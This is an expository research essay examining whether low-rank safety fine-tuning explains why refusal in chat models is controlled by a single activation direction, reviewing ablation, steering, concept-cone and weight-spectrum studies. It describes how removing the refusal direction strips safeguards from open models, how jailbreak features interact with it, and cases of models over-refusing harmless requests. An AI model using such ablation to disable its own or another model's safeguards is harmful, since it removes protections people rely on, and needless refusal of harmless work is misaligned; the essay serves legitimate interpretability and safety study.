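# Low-rank fine-tuning updates as an explanation for one-dimensional refusal

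## How refusal is trained and the argument from low-rank updates

When someone asks a chat model for a phishing email or instructions for building a bomb, it typically declines with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Researchers call this behavior refusal, and developers deliberately add it near the end of training.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depends on a single direction in each model's internal activity. Erasing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. It is not obvious why one direction should govern refusal of requests as varied as fraud, malware and harassment. One proposed explanation is that safety training changes the model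 only a little and in few directions, and that a choice between refusing and complying needs only one.

### From base model to chat model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since real documents contain both.

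*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes two further stages that usually follow. Both are fine-tuning, which means more training on a much smaller dataset, starting from the previous stage's weights. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to carry out requests. Safety fine-tuning then teaches it to decline harmful ones, because a model with only instruction training will attempt almost anything it is capable of.

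The core of a safety dataset is a set of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal for the model to imitate. Training only on these can teach a model to refuse harmless requests too. In one experiment in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), researchers fine-tuned six models only on refusals, with about 700 examples for each of five categories. The resulting models refused 93 to 100 percent of harmful prompts, but also 18.6 to 99.2 percent of harmless ones. Developers therefore add harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model learns to tell the two kinds of request apart. It can't do this from single words. Jain and colleagues give the examples of designing a bomb, designing a cycle and recounting the history of bombs. Only the first is unsafe, though it shares "design" with the second and "bomb" with the third.

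Developers have several ways to train on such data:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a request together with the desired answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token.
- In preference training, each request comes with a better and a worse answer. The most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point.
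- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (often a second network called a reward model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Supervised training requires the fewest resources of these methods and needs no reward model, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used it for their experiments in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. Arditi and colleagues examined 13 models that had gone through different kinds of safety training, so an explanation tied to one method would not account for their finding in all of the models.

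### Activations, weights and the weight update

Chat models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector, or list of numbers, from the first layer to the last. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector has 2,048 numbers in a small model like OLMo 2 1B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Its values on a particular prompt are called activations.

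A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across all those numbers, and a single number measures how far an activation lies along it. To find the refusal direction, researchers choose one layer and token position, average the activations there separately for harmful and harmless requests, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.

Training sets a model's weights, which then stay fixed, while its activations change with every prompt. Most weights are in matrices, and a weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Fine-tuning changes W slightly, to W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. The output for the same input therefore changes by ΔWx.

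How many directions such a shift can take depends on the rank of ΔW, the number of independent directions the matrix uses. The singular value decomposition makes this concrete by writing any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, its singular value. The piece measures how far the input lies along v, multiplies by σ, and adds that amount of u to the output. The rank is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. If there is only one piece, then

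ΔWx = σ(v·x)u

and the shift points along u for every prompt there is. Only its size varies, with v·x. A rank-one update to a matrix that writes into the residual stream therefore behaves like a detector joined to a push: v picks up some property of the input, and u is the direction of the push. If v happened to respond to harmful requests and u happened to lead to "I'm sorry," that one piece would be a refusal mechanism with a single direction. Much of the appeal of the low-rank explanation comes from this picture.

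Real updates seldom have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers measure how quickly the values fall off, and they have more than one way to do so.

Fine-tuning can also impose a low rank from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the standard method, whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes W and trains the update as a product of two thin matrices:

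ΔW = BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank cannot exceed r, a small number that the experimenter chooses before training. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, one can add BA to W and run the resulting model as usual.

A square attention matrix in GPT-3 measures 12,288 by 12,288, so full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers in it. A rank-one LoRA update has 12,288 numbers in B and 12,288 in A, or 24,576 in total, about one six-thousandth as many. A rank-four update has 98,304.

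A successful LoRA run shows that a low-rank update is enough for the task, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't limit the rank, would also produce a low-rank update.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the explanation comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Safety fine-tuning makes small, low-rank weight updates.
2. A low-rank weight update produces a low-dimensional change in activations.
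3. A refuse-or-comply objective needs only one coordinate, and training finds the simplest solution.
4. None of this depends on the particular safety data.

Conclusion: independently trained models each acquire a single refusal direction.

The conclusion predicts that each model will have one refusal direction, but not whether the directions in two models represent the same thing.

Low rank alone supports only the conclusion that refusal uses few directions. Getting from few to one requires premise 3, which relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to settle on solutions that use few features when several would fit the data. But if training reliably finds a one-coordinate solution, it could presumably do so with a high-rank update as well, and the low-rank premises would then add very little to the explanation. Anyone who explains one-dimensional refusal by low rank therefore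 has to show that low rank contributes something simplicity bias alone would not.

Premise 3 can also be read too broadly. The decision to refuse or comply is binary, but it takes a good deal of knowledge to recognize that designing a bomb is unsafe and recounting the history of bombs is not. The premise is plausible for the last step, where the model acts on a judgment it has already formed, but it doesn't cover how many directions go into forming that judgment.

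### Where the premises come from

The idea that fine-tuning needs to adjust only a few numbers predates the work on refusal. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) used a fixed random projection to map d numbers onto all of a pretrained model's weights, and trained only those d numbers. They then measured the smallest d that reached 90 percent of the score from full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, it was 207 on a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 on a similar task with pairs of questions. Both tasks require a yes-or-no answer, as refusal does. Larger models tended to need a smaller d.

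This experiment counts free parameters, which is different from measuring the rank of a matrix. A single free parameter that scales a random pattern across all the weights changes every matrix in the model, and each of those changes will generally have full rank. A task can therefore need very few free parameters and still produce high-rank updates.

Inspired by the earlier result, Hu and colleagues hypothesized that weight updates have a low "intrinsic rank," and they tested whether restricting the rank hurt performance. On GPT-3 it mostly did not. When they adapted two attention matrices in each layer, rank one scored 73.4 percent on translating questions into database queries, and rank 64 scored 73.5. When they adapted only one of the two matrices, rank one did worse, scoring 68.8 percent against 70.5 at rank four. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, such as adapting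 a model to a language absent from its pretraining. None of their tasks involved safety. "Rank one" also applied to each matrix separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so adapting two matrices per layer gave the whole model 192 rank-one updates, each of which could write in a different direction.

Premise 1 entered the LoRA literature as a hypothesis, but later papers have tended to drop that hedge. *MAP* (2025), for instance, presents low intrinsic rank as an observation about fine-tuning and credits it to Aghajanyan and colleagues, who had measured something else.

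More recently, Jain and colleagues studied safety training specifically and found that safety fine-tuning altered weights in a few directions that responded mainly to unsafe inputs. The activations on unsafe inputs also came to vary mostly along one line. The largest singular value of their covariance matrix made up nearly 62 percent of the total, against 12 percent for safe inputs. This seems to fit premises 1 and 2, but most of the work used a small model and an artificial grammar. That model was trained to answer every unsafe input with the same "null" token, which makes a single dominant direction less surprising.

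Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated that about 2.5 percent of the ranks in the weight matrices of Llama 2 chat models are critical for safety but not for general ability. This supports only a weaker form of premise 1, because 2.5 percent of a matrix 4,096 wide is still around a hundred directions, and the estimate describes the finished weights rather than the update made by safety training.

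The "one coordinate" in premise 3 closely resembles an idea in the paper *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, which proposes that safety training teaches a model an implicit binary classification, to fulfill a request or refuse it.

No single author seems to have made the whole argument. The closest is a footnote in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 blog post in which Arditi and colleagues previewed their paper. They cite a growing impression that fine-tuning does not change weights very much or build new circuits (sets of components that jointly compute something), and instead "nudges" activations toward subspaces that bring out the desired behavior. They offered this to explain why their search for a refusal circuit had made little progress, but did not derive a single direction from it.

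Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank-one LoRA was enough to make three reasoning models refuse harmful questions. They suggest that the single refusal direction may be the reason, which reverses the inference from low-rank updates to one-dimensional refusal. Their full fine-tuning runs produced updates of fairly high rank, which is a problem for premise 1 as it stands. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) lists the refusal direction, the sparse safety regions and the minimal weight changes as separate lines of work. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) wrote that an explanation for why refusal collapses to so few dimensions had remained elusive. Labunets proposes that the repetitive openings of training refusals concentrate the learning signal. This conflicts with premise 4 because it makes the result depend on the data.

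The main rival to the whole argument is that pretraining already supplies the direction and safety fine-tuning merely puts it to use.

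## What it means for refusal to be one-dimensional

The claim that a model has a single refusal direction can mean several things, some of which need no explanation. The meaning worth explaining comes from a particular experiment.

### The direction and the two tests

Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a virus that destroys data, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. At a given layer and token position, they computed

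r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

where μ is the average activation over each set. This is the difference-in-means formula. The vector r has a direction, and its length is the distance between the two averages.

The subtraction gives some vector whatever the prompts are, so r means little until it passes two tests:

- Removal: subtract from the model's activations whatever lies along r, keep the rest, and give the model harmful requests. If refusal depends on r, the model should stop refusing.
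- Addition: add r to the model's activations on harmless requests. If r is enough to cause refusal, the model should start refusing.

Either test could mislead on its own. Removing a direction could stop refusals only because it reduces the model's output to gibberish, and adding a direction could cause refusals even if the model never uses that direction in normal operation.

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on all 13 of their models, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested removal on 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories of harm, and gave the answers two scores. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot." The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content,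 labels safe.

In Llama 3 8B, removal cut the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores differ because some answers neither refuse nor cause harm. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Llama 3 70B after removal explained that there is none.

The addition test used 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The models normally answered these instructions but refused them when r was added. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

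With r removed, the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1 percent on average, so removal did not simply break them. But all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what developers train models to refuse. Even without the direction, Llama 3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat that sentence, so r does not merely control the wording of refusals.

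In the Llama 2 models, however, the direction only partly controlled refusal. With the direction removed and no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9 percent of 159 requests from another test set, HarmBench. With Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it gave harmful answers to 4.4 percent. The same instructions barely affected Qwen 7B. Something other than this direction seems able to keep Llama 2 from complying.

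Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions, then kept the one that did best on a separate set of prompts. They were also cautious about the result, describing the paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the direction. Other directions might therefore work as well. They also don't know what the direction means. It might represent harm or danger rather than refusal, or something with no simple name.

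### Three claims under one name

"Refusal is one-dimensional" can refer to a claim about means, a claim about control or a claim about variance.

The means claim is that the average harmful activation and the average harmless activation differ along one line. This is true of any two averages, because a line runs through any two points. Comparing questions about cooking with questions about football would also give one direction. The averages of k groups can differ along as many as k − 1 directions, so an experimenter who compares only two groups will get one direction however many the model uses.

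The control claim is that removing one direction stops refusal and adding it causes refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested this claim, and it could have turned out false.

The variance claim is that activations on refused prompts differ from each other mostly along one direction. Jain and colleagues' figure for unsafe inputs was a measurement of variance. Such measurements describe where activations lie and involve no intervention on the model.

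A toy model shows that the control claim can hold without the variance claim. Suppose that each activation has three numbers, that the model refuses whenever the first is above 1, and that eight requests produce these activations:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Email | (2, 10, 0) | (0, 10, 0) |
| Software | (2, −10, 0) | (0, −10, 0) |
| Chemistry | (2, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 10) |
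| Money | (2, 0, −10) | (0, 0, −10) |

The harmful average is (2, 0, 0) and the harmless average is (0, 0, 0), so r = (2, 0, 0). Removing this direction sets the first number to zero, and the model never refuses. Adding r to the harmless activations raises their first number to 2, and the model refuses all four harmless requests. This one direction controls refusal completely, but the activations for refused requests don't vary along it, because their first number is always 2. All their variation comes from the topic. Even across all eight requests, the refusal coordinate accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance.

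A direction can also account for most of the variance but have no effect on refusal. This could happen if one number represented the length of the request and lengths varied enormously.

### Searching for more directions

The removal test can show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for others. They searched by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, rather than by averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until it passed both tests with little effect on harmless answers. They used seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

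They then searched for whole regions in which every direction works, which they call concept cones. An N-dimensional cone starts from N vectors at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N, and contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. With two vectors this is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is like the space in the corner of a room. The rule against negative values is there because moving backward along a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

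To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but more of the directions sampled from the larger cones had little effect. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, bigger models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B). In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four didn't help. So the difference-in-means direction is not unique, although five dimensions is very few in a space of thousands.

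It's harder to say whether the additional directions are additional mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular refusal directions often weren't independent. When they removed one, the activations in later layers also became less aligned with the other. They therefore set a standard stricter than perpendicularity, representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the activations just as aligned with the other.

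Several refusal directions met this standard, both with each other and with the difference-in-means direction, but they were weaker than the difference-in-means direction. Removing the first of them led to harmful answers about 36 percent of the time in one model, compared with 53 to 80 percent across the seven models when the difference-in-means direction was removed. Each further search tended to find an even weaker direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that they were not all equivalent.

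Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target answers for their search by removing or adding the difference-in-means direction. They therefore trained every new direction to reproduce the effects of the original one, which limited how different the new directions could be.

### What further safety training adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a model's activations before and after safety fine-tuning. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that already refuses plainly harmful requests. They trained it to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training, such as a harmful request presented as part of a story. The training data had 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless examples.

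For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones. They then used singular value decomposition to split the change into perpendicular components, ranked by size. Their measure of dimension, effective rank, is the number of components needed to cover a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values. (Stable rank, which is more common in work on weight updates, is a different measure.)

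After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank of the change was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20, and fell back to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, it was still rising at the last layer. The number of directions training uses can therefore depend on the layer and the training method, even for the same model and nearly the same requests.

The largest component responded to harmful subject matter and predicted refusal well in the later layers. Removing it left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. The smaller components responded to typical features of jailbreaks. One responded to words like "imagine" and "hypothetical," and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. A third responded when a prompt combined "imagine" with an instruction to begin the answer "Sure, I'm happy to help." When that component was removed, the model stopped refusing one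 family of jailbreaks but still refused others.

Pan and colleagues also traced how the components affect each other from layer to layer. The ChatGPT component strengthened the largest component later in the network, while the "hypothetical" component weakened it. When they suppressed most of the small components and left the largest alone, the activations still shifted along the largest one, and refusals fell. In this model, several directions affect refusal, and much of their effect passes through the largest one.

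The training targets make the supervised result less surprising. Pan and colleagues' appendix describes them as labels, "safe" or "unsafe," and a model probably doesn't need more than one direction to learn to produce one of two labels. DPO trained the model on full written answers, and the last layer then used more than one direction.

### Different kinds of refusal

A model may also decline because a question lacks information or the task is beyond its abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, assembled 11 categories of requests that call for something other than a straightforward answer. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat it as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). One category covers harmless requests that models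 refuse by mistake. In three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the team computed a difference-in-means direction for each category from 32 of its requests and 32 ordinary ones.

They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling error doesn't explain this, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or more. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals over missing information or ability.

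A similarity of 0.5 could come from the method, even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common. Ten of the 11 directions use ordinary requests from the same pool, so they all subtract nearly the same average. If two category averages and that shared average are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions meet at 60 degrees, which has a cosine of exactly 0.5.

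The addition test, which gives stronger evidence, found that ten of the 11 directions at high strengths made all three models refuse at least 85 percent of both harmful and harmless requests. The direction for incomplete requests did so only in Gemma, with a weaker effect in Llama 3 8B and no clear effect in Qwen 7B. Very different directions will look alike when a model refuses nearly everything, so the lower strengths are more informative. At strength 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse all harmful requests and 66 percent of harmless ones. At strength 30, the direction for help with crimes made it refuse 98 percent of harmful requests and 66 percent of harmless ones. The directions differed in the strength they needed, but a given rate of refusal on harmful requests came with a similar rate on harmless ones. Joad and colleagues call this a "shared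 one-dimensional control knob."

The kind of refusal did change. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, adding the treated-as-a-person direction led it to answer that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. Adding the direction for incomplete requests led it to say that it didn't understand. This pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the treated-as-a-person direction mostly produced ordinary safety refusals.

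The removal results are harder to interpret. In a test that pooled all the categories, removing any one category's direction ended at most 14.1 percent of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 ended 81.1 percent. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core. But they also report that removing the general safety direction ended most safety refusals in a separate test, yet only 1.8 percent of Gemma's refusals on the pooled set, where most requests came from the safety-related categories. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the addition results are better evidence for a common control.

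### Can many directions share one control?

Defenders of the one-dimensional account can reply that all these directions might act through a single control. For example, consider another toy model whose activations consist of two numbers, a and b, and which refuses whenever a + b is above 1.5. Harmful requests produce (1, 1) and harmless ones produce (0, 0).

Removing either a or b from a harmful activation leaves a sum of 1, so the model complies. Adding 2 to either number on a harmless request makes the sum 2, so the model refuses. The two directions are perpendicular, and each passes both tests. Every direction between them also passes, because removing it leaves a sum of at most 1 and adding a vector of length 2 along it gives a sum of at least 2. These directions form a two-dimensional concept cone, even though the model's decision depends on only one quantity, a + b.

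The cones may even be evidence for a common control. If the model had two separate routes to refusal, either of which was enough, it would still refuse after one was removed, so neither direction would pass the removal test. If many directions can each stop most refusals alone, they probably affect something that the routes share. Pan and colleagues' small components are consistent with this, since they work partly by shifting the largest component.

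Representational independence is the main difficulty for this reply. If every refusal depended on the difference-in-means direction, no intervention could reduce refusal without also changing how strongly activations align with that direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that can be used to reduce refusal while leaving that alignment nearly unchanged. Their search enforced independence only over the first 90 percent of layers, so the different routes to refusal could still join near the output, or they could join earlier along a direction that nobody has measured. In either case, refusal would have a single control, different from the vector that Arditi and colleagues found.

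### What remains to be explained

There is good evidence that in many chat models, one direction, computed from a few hundred varied prompts, is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests, with little effect on the model's other abilities. Low-rank updates would have to explain this sense of one-dimensional refusal. In the seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues studied, refusal is not one-dimensional in the stronger sense that only one direction can control it.

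The models seem to send most refusals of harmful requests through a shared step that a single direction can switch on or off, even though the model families come from four developers and had different training data. They could in principle have learned a separate way to refuse each kind of harmful request. Fine-tuning may not have created the direction, since Arditi and colleagues found it active in base models too.

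Low rank is only indirectly relevant to this claim. It limits how many directions a weight update can move activations in, whereas the claim is about which direction controls refusal. An explanation based on low rank must also be consistent with the five-dimensional cones and with Llama 2, where the direction only partly controlled refusal.

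## What it means for a weight update to be low-rank

Premise 1 claims that the update from safety fine-tuning is small and that it has low rank. Neither claim implies the other. Adding a tiny random number to every weight gives a small update of full rank, and adding a single large rank-one matrix gives a large update of low rank.

Ordinary fine-tuning updates are not literally low-rank, because almost none of their singular values are exactly zero. Researchers instead use looser measures of rank, which can differ so much that the same update has 97 percent of the maximum rank by one measure and 10 percent by another.

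### Six measures of rank

Several of the measures use a piece's energy, which is its singular value squared. Its share of the total energy is

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

with the pieces in order from strongest to weakest. The measures are:

- Exact rank: the number of singular values above zero.
- Threshold count: the number of singular values that are at least a chosen fraction of the largest, such as 1 percent.
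- 90 percent energy rank: the smallest number of pieces that together hold 90 percent of the energy.
- Entropy effective rank: exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values.
- Participation ratio: 1/Σpᵢ².
- Stable rank: the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest piece, which equals 1/p₁.

If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, all of these measures equal k except the 90 percent energy rank, which is about 0.9k. The measures diverge when the nonzero singular values are unequal. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. The largest has an energy (its square) of 100 and the energies of the other 99 add up to 99, for a total of 199.

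| Measure | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 100 | all the singular values are above zero |
| Threshold count (1 percent) | 100 | all are above 0.1 |
| Entropy effective rank | about 88 | q is 10/109 once and 1/109 for the rest |
| 90 percent energy rank | 81 | the strong piece and 80 weak ones reach 180 of 199 |
| Participation ratio | about 3.9 | 199² / (100² + 99) |
| Stable rank | about 2.0 | 199 / 100 |

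It is equally reasonable to say that this matrix has one dominant direction or that it has 100 directions. The detector-and-push picture of a rank-one update fits the dominant component well, but the other components hold half of the energy.

Exact rank, participation ratio and stable rank all belong to one family, the Rényi ranks:

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

Setting α to 0 in R_α gives the exact rank, setting it to 2 gives the participation ratio, and letting it grow without limit gives the stable rank. A higher α puts more emphasis on the strongest pieces, and for any matrix, R_α either falls or stays the same as α rises. A stable rank well below the exact rank therefore needs a baseline for comparison before it can count as a finding about fine-tuning.

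### The noise baseline

The obvious comparison is a random matrix of the same shape. If a matrix has m rows and n columns of independent random numbers with variance 1, its total energy is about mn and its largest singular value is about √m + √n. Its stable rank is then about

mn / (√m + √n)²

A random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, so one that is 100 wide has a stable rank of about 25 without any structure. A value of 25 would therefore not be a sign of a targeted update, but the 2.0 in the example would be.

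*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) makes this comparison for each of the softer measures. In the main experiments, Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights (the two main kinds of matrix in each layer) of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. One run on each model used 10,000 examples from Alpaca-cleaned, a set of everyday instructions with answers. For the baseline, Altaf randomly initialized the same model twice and took the difference between the two sets of weights.

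These are the results for the Qwen instruction update, as averages over 168 matrices and as a share of the maximum rank:

| Measure | Instruction update | Pretrained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (1 percent) | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| 90 percent energy rank | 54.1% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 53.7% | 75.4% |
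| Stable rank | 9.7% | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The update is almost indistinguishable from noise by threshold count, which is what Altaf concluded at first, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The threshold count also depends heavily on an arbitrary cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1 percent to 10 percent of the largest singular value lowers the count to 79 percent for the update but only to 96 percent for noise.

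The measures disagree because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Its strongest direction holds 4.2 percent of the energy on average, compared with 0.6 percent for noise. The strengths fall slowly after the first few directions, and the tail holds most of the energy. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats fine-tuning updates similarly, as a low-rank signal plus a remainder that behaves like a random matrix.

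### How many directions is "low"?

The attention query and output matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B are 896 by 896, so their maximum rank is 896. The stable rank of the update is about 29 in the query matrices and 51 in the output matrices, compared with 224 for noise. Both values are lower than the average of 0.097 of the maximum, which would be about 87 directions in a matrix this size. That average also includes matrices of other shapes.

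SmolLM2-360M has more concentrated updates. In its attention output matrices, which are 960 wide and write directly into the residual stream, the stable rank of the update averages about 10.

These values are all far below those of noise, but far above one. A stable rank of 10 means that the strongest direction has a tenth of the energy. The other nine-tenths could be spread over hundreds of directions, so ten directions don't necessarily contain the update. In the Qwen update, it took more than half of the available directions to hold 90 percent of the energy.

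Another method is to count the singular values that are larger than the largest one in a random matrix of the same size. Altaf did this for the updates from thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The average count per matrix ranged from 22 in Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct to 243 in Qwen3-8B. If the long tail is just noise, this count is roughly the rank of the signal in each matrix, and each model has over a hundred such matrices.

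### Fine-tuning on other kinds of text

A concentrated update could still be specific to teaching a model to behave well. To check, Altaf fine-tuned the same models on text with no such content: Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with each document's words shuffled. These runs used the same optimizer settings and number of training tokens as the instruction runs.

For preference training, Altaf ran DPO on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, using 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The control run used the same pairs but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn.

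| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 0.053 | not run |
| Preferences, half swapped | 0.055 | not run |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

Training Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave updates with nearly the same stable rank. On SmolLM2, the differences were larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the stable rank for instructions fell between the other two. The code runs took fewer optimizer steps because Python files are long. An extra code run with as many steps as the instruction run gave a stable rank further from that of instructions in both models. So the data and the amount of training affect how concentrated the update is, but instruction training doesn't stand out.

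The preference result is more striking because only one of the two models learned anything about preferences, yet their updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank. On about 190 new pairs, the normally trained model preferred the better answer 65 percent of the time (74 percent in a repeat run), while the model trained on swapped labels did so 51 percent of the time, or chance. The control is limited because the two runs share half of their labels, 65 percent is a weak preference, and Altaf tried it on only one model.

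Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update in both models, with 9 percent of the energy in a single direction in Qwen and 21 percent in SmolLM2. A model can learn little from such text beyond which words are common. Altaf tested whether the strongest direction simply raised the probability of common words, but the updates from instructions and code did this too, so the concentration remains unexplained. This complicates the low-rank explanation of refusal, which treats concentration as a sign that the model has learned one simple distinction.

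In the controls, training on Wikipedia or Python produces updates about as concentrated as those from training on instructions, yet knowledge of Wikipedia or Python is not one-dimensional in any obvious sense. If that degree of concentration were enough to make a learned behavior one-dimensional, it should have the same effect on what a model learns from code, so something besides the spectrum of the update must distinguish refusal.

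### Shape and direction

Two updates can have the same stable rank but point in different directions. Altaf therefore compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of updates, using a score that is 1 when the two sets span the same space. In SmolLM2, two instruction runs with different random seeds and data samples scored 0.51. An instruction run and a Wikipedia run scored 0.13, and random directions would score 0.02. In Qwen, the three scores were 0.32, 0.22 and 0.04.

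The training data thus affects the directions of a model's update more than the update's concentration. Premise 4 says that the particular safety data doesn't matter. Altaf's results make this fairly plausible for the shape of the spectrum but much less plausible for the directions, which are what matter for a refusal direction.

A weight difference can easily have a lower stable rank than the noise baseline. The released weights of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, include a base model and a supervised model that appears to have been trained from it. Altaf found that the two are unrelated. The cosine similarity between their weights is 0.00, and the supervised model's true starting point is a checkpoint on a separate branch. The difference between the two unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the real supervised update's 0.080 and well below the 0.336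 for noise. Any two trained networks may differ in a concentrated way, whether or not one came from the other.

The thirteen released pairs followed the same pattern as the small fine-tunes. Their threshold counts were 91 to 99 percent of the maximum, and their stable ranks were lower than those of noise by factors of 1.6 to 27. The updates for models specialized for code or mathematics were sometimes more concentrated than the update for the chat model from the same base, and sometimes less.

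None of Altaf's own fine-tunes used a refusal dataset. Developers of the released chat models may well have included refusals, but mixed with other training data. The results therefore show that instruction and preference training in general produce no distinctive pattern in the spectrum, but an update trained on refusals alone could still be different.

### Earlier reports of high-rank updates

Two well-known papers had already described fine-tuning updates as high-rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. They measured the updates' 90 percent energy rank, which is the number of directions needed to capture 90 percent of an update's energy. By 250 million tokens, this rank was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it kept growing. In one attention matrix 4,096 wide,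 the update's spectrum resembled that of the pretrained weights, which needed about 2,000 directions to reach 90 percent.

Biderman and colleagues did not measure updates from instruction tuning and acknowledged that these might have lower rank. Altaf's instruction runs suggest that the rank isn't much lower by this measure. The runs used about 5 million tokens in total, around one-fiftieth as many as Biderman and colleagues' earliest checkpoint, but the 90 percent energy rank was still 54 percent of the maximum in Qwen and 44 percent in SmolLM2.

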